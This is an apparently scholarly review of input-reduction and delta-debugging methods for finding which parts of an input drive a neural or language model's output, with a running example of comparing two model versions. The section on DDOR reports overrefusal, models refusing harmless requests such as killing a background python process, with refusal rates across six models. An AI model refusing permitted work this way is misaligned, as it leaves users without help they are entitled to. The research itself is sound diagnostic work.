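In 2018, researchers found that neural networks often gave the same answer to a question after losing nearly all of its words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called their method input reduction. It starts from the model's prediction *y* for a text *x* and gives each word *xᵢ* an importance score:

*f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *xᵢ*)

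Here *f* is the probability that the model assigns to *y*. The method deletes the word with the lowest score, scores the remaining words again, and repeats this while the prediction stays the same. Computing the scores directly takes one run of the model per word. Feng and colleagues instead estimated all the scores from one forward and backward pass through the network, which requires access to its weights. To find the shortest text that keeps the prediction, they also tried deleting each of up to five of the least important words at each step.

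Feng and colleagues used three tasks. In SQuAD, a reading test, the model marks the part of a paragraph that answers a question. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers questions about pictures. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA and the second sentence in SNLI, and left the rest of the input unchanged.

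Often only one or two words remained after deletion. The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one case, the model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

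Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still answer by giving crowd workers either the full or the shortened text of 200 examples per task that the model had got right. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the test after an attempted remedy. The SQuAD scores give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People, full text | People, shortened text | People, shortened text after the remedy |
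|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |

Workers also compared each shortened text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random. On SQuAD they preferred the method's version 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

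In one example, the question becomes ambiguous after the first deletion. According to its paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word deleted is "Broncos", so nobody can tell which team the question is about. The model still picks Stanford, and its confidence stays at about 0.9 as more words are deleted, down to "Where did practice Super?" It evidently didn't need the team's name to choose between the two places, a fault that its correct answer had hidden.

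Feng and colleagues attribute these results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability on sensible inputs, but never for being unsure about senseless ones. Copies saved earlier in training behaved much the same, so stopping sooner wouldn't have helped. The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. A method that always deletes the least important word can therefore delete one that was important just a step earlier.

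Their remedy was to train the models further on ordinary examples and shortened ones together, maximizing

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ *H*(*f*(*y* | *x̃*))

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples. The second, weighted by λ, rewards high entropy *H* on the shortened texts *x̃*, which means spreading the probability over many possible answers. Training with this objective hardly changed accuracy on ordinary examples. The average SQuAD remainder grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, and one question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" Feng and colleagues also tried training on randomly shortened texts, which did not have this effect. Retraining doesn't help someone who is comparing two released versions, because it replaces them with new models.

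Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, dispute the explanation. They repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, which were pretrained on large amounts of general text. The remainders were neither longer nor easier to understand. Under the explanation they should have been both, because earlier research had found that the confidence of such models was more accurate. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, and BERT was more confident about the short question than the original in 85% of cases. A simplified form of the remedy again produced longer remainders, but it lowered the models' scores on other datasets by an average of 2.7 points.

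The most common result on SQuAD, in 40% of cases, was deletion of the entire question. In those cases the model could produce the answer from the paragraph alone, and the empty-prompt check before a ddmin run would have excluded them. The models in both studies also had no way to reject a question that made no sense.

### When the nonsense is the finding

If the remainder makes no sense to a person but still produces the behavior, that is a real fact about the model, and it may be the important one. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used such remainders to test whether networks that detect security bugs in C and C++ code respond to the bugs themselves. They ran ddmin on the tokens of programs that a network had correctly flagged. ddmin kept a deletion only if the network still flagged the program, the code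 still compiled, and a separate checker found either the original bug or no bug. The last condition ruled out deletions that introduced a new bug, which the network could have rightly flagged.

Suneja and colleagues then checked whether the reduced programs still contained the original bug. One program copied 11 characters into a space meant for 10, and the network still flagged it after the reducer had deleted the copying. In the table below, recall is the share of buggy programs that a network flagged. Signal-aware recall counts only the flagged programs that still contained the bug after reduction. The ranges cover three types of network.

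| Programs | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic) | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 98.6–99.9% | 76.0–77.0% |
| From GitHub projects | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% |

The drop suggests that the networks had learned quirks of the datasets. The signal-aware figures are upper limits, because where ddmin stopped at a remainder containing the bug, a smaller one without it may exist. The conditions on the code also limited how much could be removed. The reducer could shorten at least 85% of the flagged programs, by 39% to 46% on average, and most of the failures came from code that wouldn't compile. A prompt reducer could add similar conditions by having a second language model check that the remainder is readable and still contains the same request, though that model would make more mistakes than a compiler.

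Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, give the idea of a remainder that works an exact definition. A sufficient input subset is a set *S* of words or pixels for which

*f*(*x*_S) ≥ τ

where *x*_S is the input with everything outside *S* blanked out and τ is a threshold for the model's decision. No smaller set inside *S* should be enough, although their algorithm guarantees only that no single word or pixel can go, as ddmin does.

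The algorithm repeatedly blanks out the least useful remaining word until none are left, then restores words in reverse order until *f* reaches τ. Because it keeps removing words after *f* falls below τ, it can sometimes get past a pair of words that must be removed together, where ddmin would stop. Next it blanks out the subset it has found and searches the rest of the text for another. In one beer review, it found three separate subsets, each enough for the model to predict a good score for aroma, whereas one run of ddmin would return a single trigger. However, the first pass over the landlord's 61 words would need 61 + 60 + … + 1 = 1,891 scores. Each score would have to estimate the size of the gap between the versions, which takes more replies than a yes or no.

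Carter and colleagues also used the subsets to compare two networks that predicted beer scores about equally well. A subset that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other. Grouping similar subsets from many reviews showed why. One network relied on short phrases of general praise, such as "delicious" and "very nice", while the other relied more on combinations such as "complex" with "aroma". This resembles comparing two model versions, and the explanation came from looking at many subsets together, since any single one would have shown much less.

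Some differences of this kind come from chance. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in each of a set of small photographs, choosing those most useful to one network. That network still named the object correctly 94.8% of the time. Another network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, was correct 25.8% of the time; guessing among the ten kinds of object would give 10%. The remaining pixels still contained real patterns that a person can't see, since networks trained only on such 5% images did almost as well on new 5% images as ordinary networks do on full photographs.

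Remainders made of words seem to depend less on chance. Longpre and colleagues found a 57% overlap between remainders from different training runs of the same model, compared with 14% for randomly shortened questions. On models trained on other datasets, the remainders still closed nearly half the gap between random fragments and full questions. Feng and colleagues found that a network of a different design gave the same label to 81.3% of 150 shortened SNLI sentences. Guessing among the three labels would give about a third.

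The counter-argument therefore holds, but it supports a narrower claim than a developer may want. If the new version declines "locks Friday" and the old one doesn't, the difference is real and may be important. The new version might now react to the word "locks" itself and might also decline a question about a garden shed. Or the difference might come from chance in training and affect no prompt that a user would write. A new version built from the old one's weights should differ less by chance than two networks trained from scratch, but the photographs show that accuracy on ordinary inputs isn't enough to determine how much.

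### Evidence from large language models

Few studies have tested this effect on large language models. In the closest one, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) ran ddmin on the worked examples in a prompt for six open models. They removed 65% of the characters on average without changing the logical content of the output. ddmin tended to keep labels and formulas and remove ordinary prose.

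In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt deleted words by part of speech from the questions in five standard tests, then gave the shortened questions to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest filter removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other small words. Accuracy fell, and some models compensated with longer answers. For GPT-5.4, questions shrank by about 15 tokens on average, while answers grew by 18. Stricter filters that kept little more than nouns and numbers reduced accuracy to as low as single digits. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a gentler method, deletes the tokens that matter least. Cutting prompts by 20% this way preserved performance for most models on four tasks.

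Some of the loss in *CAVEWOMAN* probably comes from changed meaning rather than broken grammar. The mildest filter deletes "of", "per" and "before", which can change the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the next one deletes "not".

These results don't show that current models are free of the problem that Feng and colleagues found. A fixed filter shows what happens to a typical question, whereas a reducer tries many deletions and keeps whichever ones work. Even if nearly every four-word fragment of a prompt fails, the search can find the exception. Unlike the networks of 2018, however, chat models can ask what the user means. An oracle that requires the old version to write the letter, and not merely to avoid declining, would therefore reject many fragments because the model would ask for clarification instead.

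### Deleting only what the grammar allows

A reducer can avoid broken sentences by deleting only words the sentence can do without. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) used this approach to find errors in Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues translated each sentence and shortened copies of it, and reported a likely error when a shorter copy's translation contained too many words missing from the longer one's translation.

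The program first builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. It then uses a table to decide which words it may delete. It always keeps subjects, main verbs and objects, because they form the core of the sentence. It may delete most adjectives and similar modifiers, but it may delete other words only together with the words attached to them. For example, it can't delete just "later" from "comes a little later". Google Translate mistranslated "affecting" in the sentence "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie", but translated it correctly after the program deleted "similarly". Producing the shorter sentences takes about 0.09 seconds, which is very little compared with the time taken by ten model calls per test.

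This kind of pruning keeps the core of every sentence, so it leaves longer prompts than deleting single words does. It might reduce the landlord's two sentences to "Rent is late. The letter should say that I will change the locks." That is 13 words, compared with four for "rent late change locks". It also leaves out whose rent is late, so even a grammatical cut can remove something that matters.

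Keeping a sentence grammatical doesn't stop its meaning from being reversed either. The table in Zhang and colleagues' method lists negation among the parts that can be deleted, so "I will not cut off his heating" can become the threat "I will cut off his heating". The method also drops most subordinate clauses, including conditions such as "if the court allows it". For prompts, a safer rule would be to delete a "not" or an "if" clause only together with the whole statement it limits, though this would make some results longer still.

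## What have studies of delta debugging on language-model prompts found?

Three studies from 2026 ran delta debugging on prompts for large language models. One looked for the words that make a model refuse a harmless request, another for the passages that led to a wrong answer, and a third for the parts of a worked example that a model needs. Each tested one model at a time, so none measured a difference between versions. But they show how many tests a reduction takes, what kind of text it leaves, and whether that text has the same effect elsewhere.

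### Which words make a model refuse?

Overrefusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) used ddmin on refused prompts to find the words responsible. The program splits a prompt into sentences and deletes as many as it can. If only one sentence is left, it splits that sentence at the spaces and deletes words. It tests only complements, as the code in *The Fuzzing Book* does. It queries the model once per candidate at temperature zero, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small model built for the purpose, labels the reply as a refusal or not.

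In one example from the DDOR paper, a model refuses the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", and DDOR reduces it to "kill". If that word alone causes the refusal, about six tests are enough to find it. DDOR moves on to individual words only when one sentence is left, so it would never do so on the landlord's prompt, where two sentences are necessary.

Zhou and colleagues used two collections of harmless-looking prompts for most of their tests. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, averaging 8.45 words. The hard part of OR-Bench has 1,319 prompts, averaging 18.43 words, which a language model wrote by toning down harmful requests. Most prompts of this length are a single sentence, so nearly all of DDOR's cuts must have removed individual words. The last two columns of the table show the results when another model rewrote only the fragment DDOR found.

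| Model | Calls per prompt, XSTest | Calls per prompt, OR-Bench | Share of OR-Bench prompts refused | Refusals removed by rewriting, OR-Bench | Refusals removed by rewriting, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.03 | 18.64 | 69.8% | 40.1% | 72.4% |
| gpt-5 | 11.83 | 18.39 | 66.2% | 45.8% | 83.3% |
| gpt-5-mini | 11.87 | 15.05 | 52.4% | 45.9% | 87.1% |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 7.88 | 13.51 | 44.1% | 57.0% | 83.3% |
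| qwen3-30b | 11.43 | 20.62 | 29.4% | 60.6% | 100% |
| deepseek-v3.1 | 9.38 | 19.73 | 29.4% | 62.4% | 92.3% |
| Average | 10.57 | 17.66 | 48.6% | 52.0% | 86.4% |

The average run on OR-Bench took 17.66 model calls, far fewer than ddmin's worst case of 378 for 18 words. Runs are short when a few neighbouring words are enough to cause a refusal, because the reducer can then discard large blocks early. DDOR also saves calls by never repeating a test. With ten replies per test, as in the five-run comparison of two versions, the same search would take about 177 calls.

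To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues had three experts relabel 400 replies from the reduction runs, half of which the judge had labelled as refusals. The experts confirmed 194 of the 200 refusals and all 200 non-refusals. The agreement is good, but a reducer relies on the judge repeatedly. If 3% of the refusal labels are wrong, a run that accepts five cuts has about a 14% chance of accepting at least one by mistake.

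### What do the fragments look like?

Zhou and colleagues analysed 994 fragments that DDOR found for gpt-5 on OR-Bench. They grouped the fragments by meaning into 15 clusters, the largest about illegal behaviour and surveillance, and concluded that all of them concern safety. Some fragments read like search terms, such as "explosive device" and "obtain drugs". Others are garbled, such as "some questionable methods taxes?" and "creating a duplicate ethical?". The count of 994 seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because DDOR returns one fragment per refused prompt and gpt-5 refused only about 873 prompts (66.2% of 1,319). Fragments from repeated runs might explain the difference.

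Words like "ethical?" remain in the garbled fragments because the fragments are 1-minimal, which means that the model refused when the word was present and answered when DDOR deleted it. But each of these verdicts comes from one query, and the model may have been about equally likely to refuse or answer. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often a second query gives the same verdict.

Short, readable fragments can also mislead about why a model refused. One prompt in the paper asks how to create a misleading email for a security awareness training exercise, and DDOR reduces it to "create misleading", deleting the purpose that made the request harmless. The model may have refused the full question because it treated the stated purpose as false or failed to take it into account, and may refuse the fragment because no purpose is given. Zhou and colleagues call a fragment a minimal sufficient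 trigger and warn against taking it for the unique root cause, since different parts of a prompt can lead to refusal in different ways.

A trigger should also cause refusals in other prompts. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write new requests around one, two or three fragments on related subjects. Two other models then scored each request for harm from 1 to 5. They kept only the requests with a mid-range average score, which look risky but are probably harmless. One request, built from "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes", asked for ways to deceive the audience at a magic show. The comparison used only one target model, qwen3-30b.

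| Fragments in each new prompt | Prompts written | Prompts left after the filter | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,170 | 352 | 29.55% |
| 2 | 3,660 | 984 | 37.91% |
| 3 | 5,960 | 694 | 31.12% |

So the model refused each fragment on its own but answered about 70% of the harmless prompts that contained one. It refused 29.4% of the original OR-Bench prompts, so writing a prompt around a known trigger was no better at causing a refusal than picking one from the benchmark. The benchmark is a demanding comparison because its compilers selected prompts that several strong models had rejected. Adding a second fragment raised the refusal rate by more than chance would explain at this sample size. With two fragments, the average refusal rate across all six models was 56.5%, compared with 48.6% for the original prompts.

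The drop at three fragments probably comes from the filter. It kept 30% of the prompts with one fragment but only 12% of those with three, because the scoring models rated prompts with more triggers as more harmful. The discarded prompts were probably the ones qwen3-30b would have refused most often. The three percentages are therefore hard to compare, since the sets of prompts were very different before filtering.

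The 70% is the important figure for comparing versions. If a reducer finds that the new version declines "change locks" and the old one doesn't, the two versions might still respond alike to most ordinary requests that contain those words.

### Why do half of the refusals survive?

DDOR also repairs prompts by having GPT-4o replace the fragment with a milder expression, such as "terminate" for "kill", and leave the rest unchanged. This removed 52% of the refusals on OR-Bench and 86% on XSTest, averaged over the six models. In a separate test with the coding assistant Aider running on gpt-5-mini, it removed 121 of 191 refusals. The XSTest percentages for individual models match simple fractions such as 21/29 and 12/13, so each is probably based on 7 to 31 refused prompts, while the OR-Bench result is based on hundreds.

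Too many refusals remained after the fragment was changed for it to be the whole cause. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to other triggers that the rewrite left unchanged. ddmin returns one trigger per prompt, and an OR-Bench prompt is long enough to contain several. The results table supports this explanation, because the more OR-Bench prompts a model refuses, the fewer of its refusals the repair removes. A model that refuses readily probably reacts to more than one part of a prompt. Six models are too few to be sure of the pattern.

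Untouched triggers can't be the full explanation, though. Zhou and colleagues also let GPT-4o rewrite the entire prompt, which gave it the chance to remove every trigger. It removed 64% of the refusals on OR-Bench, so more than a third survived even that. (On XSTest it removed 83%, slightly fewer than rewriting the fragment did.)

Some of these refusals are probably justified. Zhou and colleagues found harmful requests among the supposedly harmless ones in OR-Bench, including one about making illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. Three experts judged a sample that included 150 prompts from the hard set, and the reported error rates imply that they considered 56 of these harmful. A rewrite that keeps the meaning of such a request ought to be refused too, because the model is reacting to what the user wants and not to the wording.

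The wording around the fragment may matter too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) has GPT-4o remove the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests used in safety training, and calls the remaining text a refusal trigger. It finds that, in the model's internal representations, the harmless requests a model rejects are closer to these triggers than the harmless requests it accepts. For example, a model trained on requests for instructions to build a bomb might become warier of any request for instructions to build something. A repair that replaces only the alarming words leaves the surrounding phrasing in place.

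The fragment may also have had little to do with the original refusal, as could be the case with "create misleading". Running the reducer again on each repaired prompt that the model still refuses could distinguish these explanations. If the reducer stops at different words, the prompt had a second trigger, and if it stops at the milder replacement, the model is probably responding to the meaning.

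### Asking the model which passages it used

DDOR's prompts were short, but Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, worked on much longer ones. Their program wraps each sentence or paragraph of the input in a pair of tags, called semantic markers, that carry a unique code. It then instructs the model to quote the passages it relies on, with their codes, before it answers. The program computes each code from the text of the passage, so it can check whether a quotation is exact.

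A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether the cited passages matter. They gave 11 models questions about an invented family, along with a long list of facts about who was married to whom and who was whose parent. When they deleted the cited facts, ten of the models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly. The eleventh, Llama 4 Maverick, answered 23.3% correctly, in some cases by finding a longer route through the family tree. When they deleted all the other facts instead, all 11 models answered every question correctly.

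These questions suit the method because each answer follows from a few facts that the model can cite. The reason for a refusal may be harder to cite, because it could be the tone of the prompt or a combination of sentences that the model wouldn't list.

The full prompt stays in place during delta debugging. The program writes the beginning of the model's answer, including a chosen subset of the citations, and lets the model continue to a conclusion. If the conclusion is still wrong, the program drops the other citations and tries a smaller subset, using the K-of-N rule to allow for chance.

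Zhu and colleagues planted false facts in a 42-passage family description. The model cited 13 passages in reaching a wrong answer, and the reducer cut these to seven, which included the planted errors. Removing any one of the seven stopped the model from giving the wrong answer.

The other case was an Amazon system that checks whether staff have entered the terms of a contract correctly. It kept reporting a mismatch between account numbers that were the same. The input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. After 28 runs, the reducer had cut the input to three paragraphs: an instruction that 12-digit account numbers should "strictly match", the line of the contract with the account number, and the corresponding data entry. The number was written with hyphens in only one of the last two. The engineers changed the instruction to allow for this difference, and the error stopped.

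This result is useful to anyone who would otherwise have to read 502 paragraphs. But the method excluded 481 of them before the reducer ran any tests, because the model hadn't cited them. It therefore can't find a passage that the model relies on without citing. The result also doesn't show that the three paragraphs alone would produce the error, since the model had access to all 502 in every run. That would be easy to check by sending only those three.

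Comparing two versions this way would be awkward when the difference is a refusal, because a version that declines to write the landlord's letter may not cite anything. Writing the first lines of the model's reply could also make it less likely to refuse, since it would seem to have already begun answering. The method also requires a provider that lets customers write those lines.

For errors that come and go, Zhu and colleagues use a suspiciousness score, which requires no cuts at all. They run the same prompt at least ten times and compute, for each passage *s*,

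score(*s*) = (share of failing runs that cite *s*) − (share of passing runs that cite *s*)

A passage scores 1 if it is cited in every failing run and no passing run, and −1 if it is cited only in passing runs. A score of −1 suggests that the model goes wrong when it overlooks the passage. In the paper's example, seven of ten runs answer "yes" to a technical question and three answer "no". One passage is cited in all three "no" runs and one of the "yes" runs, so it scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

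When nobody knows the right answer, the method counts the majority answer as passing, even if it is wrong. In the same illustration, an outdated sentence in the documentation leads the model to answer "yes", although the paper elsewhere gives the correct answer as "no". A vote among the ten runs would therefore mark the three correct runs as failures. Zhu and colleagues had more success with a real fault in the contract system, where high scores pointed to an instruction that didn't specify whether a contract or its later amendments take precedence. After an automatic tool added the missing rule, all ten runs agreed.

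A developer could adapt the score to compare two versions by replacing the failing runs with the new version's and the passing runs with the old version's. A high score would then mark a passage that the new version cites much more often than the old one does. No vote would be needed, because the developer knows which version wrote each reply. The score would still show only a correlation, so the developer would have to delete the passage to see whether it contributes to the difference in behavior.

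### How much of a worked example does a model need?

The study by Alfageeh and colleagues, whose method is called DD-FSM, reduces a prompt that teaches by example. The prompt asks a model to break programming instructions into numbered constraints and combine these in logical formulas, and it demonstrates the format on two similar instructions. The text is 1,749 characters long, apparently including a few lines of instructions around the examples. Alfageeh and colleagues reduced this one text 12 times, using six open models at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. After each cut, the model had to apply the format to two test cases, and the program returned one of three verdicts:

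- "Preserved" means that the formulas match those from the full prompt in both cases and match again when the program repeats the test.
- "Lost" means that the model doesn't produce the two formulas a case requires.
- "Unresolved" means that it produces formulas that differ from the original ones, or that match the first time but not the second.

ddmin keeps a cut only if the verdict is "preserved", so a candidate must succeed twice in a row. On average, the reducer removed 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, both at temperature zero. The part it removed most often was an explanation of how the second example differs from the first.

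In a follow-up test by Alfageeh and colleagues, some reduced prompts did not always reproduce the original output, although the paper describes the output as fully preserved. They collected ten new replies for each reduced prompt. At temperature zero, four of the six models matched the original output every time, and at 0.5 only three did. The other five of the 12 results failed to match at least once, even though each had passed its test twice during the reduction. Reduced prompts need to be checked with fresh replies because they can pass during reduction and fail later. Here that happened on a task far more mechanical than refusing.

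The reducer removed more text for larger models. In a straight-line fit to the 12 runs, every additional 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was associated with the removal of another 4.3 percentage points. Size explains about half of the variation. Which of the six models was used explains 91%, but with only two runs per model, this mostly means that a model's two runs gave similar results. For Qwen-2.5-32B, however, the reducer removed 70.4% at one temperature and 55.7% at the other, so a single run is a rough guide to how much text a model needs.

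The relation between model size and how far a prompt can be cut may also depend on the method. With DD-FSM, prompts could be cut further for Qwen-2.5-32B than for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) instead had models shorten prompts by rewriting them, and Llama-3.1-8B ended up with the shorter prompts. Each model rewrote the prompts for its own use, so this result partly reflects how much each model tends to cut when rewriting.

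### Why the shortest prompts carried over badly

Alfageeh and colleagues then gave each reduced prompt to the other five models, ten times each. These are the results for the prompts reduced at temperature zero:

| Model used for the reduction | Characters left | Other models that produced usable formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 223 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 353 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 518 | 0 of 5 |
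| gemma-2-9b-it | 639 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 905 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,077 | 5 of 5 |

Usable formulas weren't always correct. Gemma's prompt averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other five models, and Mistral's averaged 88.8%. The paper gives the accuracy of the shortest prompt, from Llama-3.3-70B, as 49% in one passage and 43% in another. The average over all pairs that gave usable output was 78.1%.

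Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that heavy cutting overfits a prompt to one model. The reducer deletes instructions and examples for anything that model does by default. If Llama-3.3-70B tends to number constraints in the expected way without an example, the reducer can delete the example, and a model with different defaults then has no information about how to number them. A prompt that has been cut less still specifies most of the format, so more models can follow it.

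The link between a prompt's length and whether other models can use it is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper lists the prompts from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B as the two shortest, but by its character counts, the prompt from Qwen-2.5-72B, which four of the five other models could use, is shorter than the one from Qwen-2.5-32B. The results for Qwen-2.5-32B are the best evidence that something other than size or temperature is involved. Reduction at temperature 0.5 left that model with a longer prompt, which all five other models could use with an average accuracy of 93.4%.

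This suggests that shortening a prompt could itself create a real difference in behavior between two versions of one model. Suppose a developer shortens the landlord's prompt using only the new version, then tries the result on the old one. The two may respond differently because the old version can't interpret a prompt cut to fit the new one. Two versions of a model probably behave more alike than models from different companies do, but even related models can fail on each other's prompts. Qwen-2.5-72B was among the five models that couldn't use the prompt from Qwen-2.5-32B. Those two differ in size rather than age, and the study has no pair of successive versions.

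A differential oracle that requires the old version to write the letter would reject a stub that the old version can't make sense of.

### Sentences, clauses or words?

None of these studies ran the same reduction with both sentences and words as the unit of deletion, so the evidence on which unit works better is indirect. DDOR uses both, but its sentence stage can rarely have had more than one sentence to reduce. Alfageeh and colleagues report how many characters they removed but not the unit of deletion, so their results don't help with this comparison.

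Reduced prompts are easier to read when the reducer removes whole sentences rather than parts of them. Amazon's engineers could see what was wrong with an instruction that demanded a strict match because the reducer had left it whole. Someone who reads the fragment "some questionable methods taxes?" has to guess what the user wanted and can't tell whether the request was harmless. Removing whole sentences also keeps a harmless purpose, such as the security training exercise, with the request when both are in the same sentence.

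Removing whole sentences also keeps the number of tests manageable for long inputs. DDOR took about 18 tests for 18 words, and the Amazon reducer took 28 runs for 21 paragraphs. Starting with individual words would waste tests on a prompt of several pages.

The drawback of a sentence-level reducer is that it can't shorten a one-sentence prompt. It can't isolate the part of "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" that triggers the refusal, while DDOR's result is short and correct. A long sentence may also contain the trigger along with a lot of irrelevant detail that the reducer can't remove.

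*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions of "skills", packages of instructions that a coding agent loads when it needs them. The agent picks a skill by its description, so a shortened description must still lead it to the right one. A language model first splits each description into clauses that express one idea each, and ddmin then deletes clauses. Gao and colleagues chose clauses over sentences or words, arguing that a sentence can hold several separate signals and that a single word rarely means much on its own. The oracle accepts a cut if, for every test request, a model still picks the right skill from a list that includes several similar ones. Descriptions became 48% shorter on average, partly because the remaining clauses were also paraphrased.

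Gao and colleagues also test each shortened description in the actual agent, because the list of similar skills is a quick approximation of the agent's real choice and can be too lenient. If the agent no longer finds the skill, they restore up to three of the deleted clauses, most helpful first. If that fails, they go back to the original description. This safeguard would be useful for any reducer with a simplified oracle.

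With units like these, the landlord's two sentences might shrink to "My tenant's rent is late. The letter should say that I will change the locks." This drops the five weeks and the Friday but keeps the request understandable. The extra tests save only four words, reducing the prompt from 19 to 15. On balance, the evidence supports cutting whole sentences first, then clauses within the remaining sentences. Cutting single words seems worth trying only on a very short prompt, and the developer should keep the longer version alongside the result.

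### Has anyone reduced a prompt against two versions?

As of October 2026, a search had found no study that shortens prompts using an oracle that compares two versions of a language model. DDOR tests whether one model refuses, Zhu and colleagues test whether one model errs, and DD-FSM and SkillReducer test whether a shorter text still does its job.

Research on version changes is closely related, but it doesn't shorten prompts. *ReCatcher* (2025) compares code-writing models before and after an update and reports, for example, that GPT-4o handles missing imports worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* don't shorten prompts either.

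*CASPER* (2026) instead groups related test cases on which a model does uniformly well or uniformly badly. It does this because a single failure is weak evidence when a model's behavior varies by chance, and an overall average hides too much. Such a group shows which kind of request an update affected, but not which part of a request is responsible, which a reducer could show.

Combining the two lines of work would take little new code. A developer could keep DDOR's search and replace its test with one that queries both versions several times. Most of the cost would come from generating the replies. It is unknown how often such a search would produce readable text, or how often the difference would recur in new replies. It is also unknown whether two successive versions are similar enough that one can interpret a prompt fitted to the other.

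## Can rewriting shorten a prompt where deletion fails?

Deleting sentences left the landlord with 19 words: "My tenant's rent is five weeks late. The letter should say that I will change the locks on Friday." A person could shorten this to "Write to my tenant: his rent is late and I'm changing the locks." Deletion can't produce that sentence, because it contains words that the two original sentences don't.

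A language model can propose such rewrites, and the differential oracle can test them just as it tests deletions. The steps form a loop:

1. A rewriting model receives the current prompt and proposes several shorter ones with the same meaning.
2. A filter discards proposals that change the meaning or read badly.
3. The oracle runs both model versions on the remaining proposals, shortest first.
4. The first proposal to pass becomes the current prompt, and the loop starts again. It stops after a set number of proposals have failed.

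One round on the landlord's 19 words might go like this:

| Proposal | Words | Filter | Do the model versions still differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't help with locking a tenant out. | 8 | rejects it as a refusal | not tested |
| Write to my tenant about his late rent and the locks. | 11 | accepts | no, both write the letter |
| Tell my tenant I'm changing the locks because his rent is late. | 12 | rejects it because the landlord gave no reason | not tested |
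| Write to my tenant: his rent is late and I'm changing the locks. | 13 | accepts | yes |
| My tenant's rent is late. The letter should say I will change the locks. | 14 | accepts | not tested, since a shorter one passed |

### Rewriting loops for programs

Engineers already use similar loops to shrink programs that trigger compiler bugs. *LPR* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combines deletion with rewriting by GPT-3.5. The tool first runs Perses, a reducer that uses the programming language's grammar to delete parts of a program. It then prompts GPT-3.5 to list the places where one of five fixed rewrites could apply, such as replacing a function call with the function's contents, and to make each rewrite separately. GPT-3.5 returns five candidates per request, and the tool keeps the smallest one that still triggers the bug. The tool then runs Perses again and repeats the cycle until the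 program stops shrinking.

A rewrite can help even if it makes the text longer. In one case, GPT-3.5 expanded a set of nested loops into hundreds of separate lines, and Perses then deleted all but the one responsible for the bug. The same can happen with prompts. For example, if "He is five weeks late with the rent" follows a sentence that introduces the tenant, changing "He" to "My tenant" adds a word but lets the reducer delete the introductory sentence.

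On 20 C programs, Perses alone left an average of 247.8 tokens and LPR left 105.8. C-Reduce, with its built-in rewrites for C, left 85.7.

In *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own rewrites. Their tool, PROJ, also starts from the output of Perses. The model has to state the purpose of each edit before making it, and the tool tests every result. The model may work on a longer program, but after five attempts without improvement the tool returns to the smallest one found so far. This work on longer programs accounted for 30% of the moves on C programs and 14% of the reduction. PROJ reduced 30 C programs to an average of 82.2 tokens, compared with 135 for C-Reduce, although C-Reduce did better on three of them.

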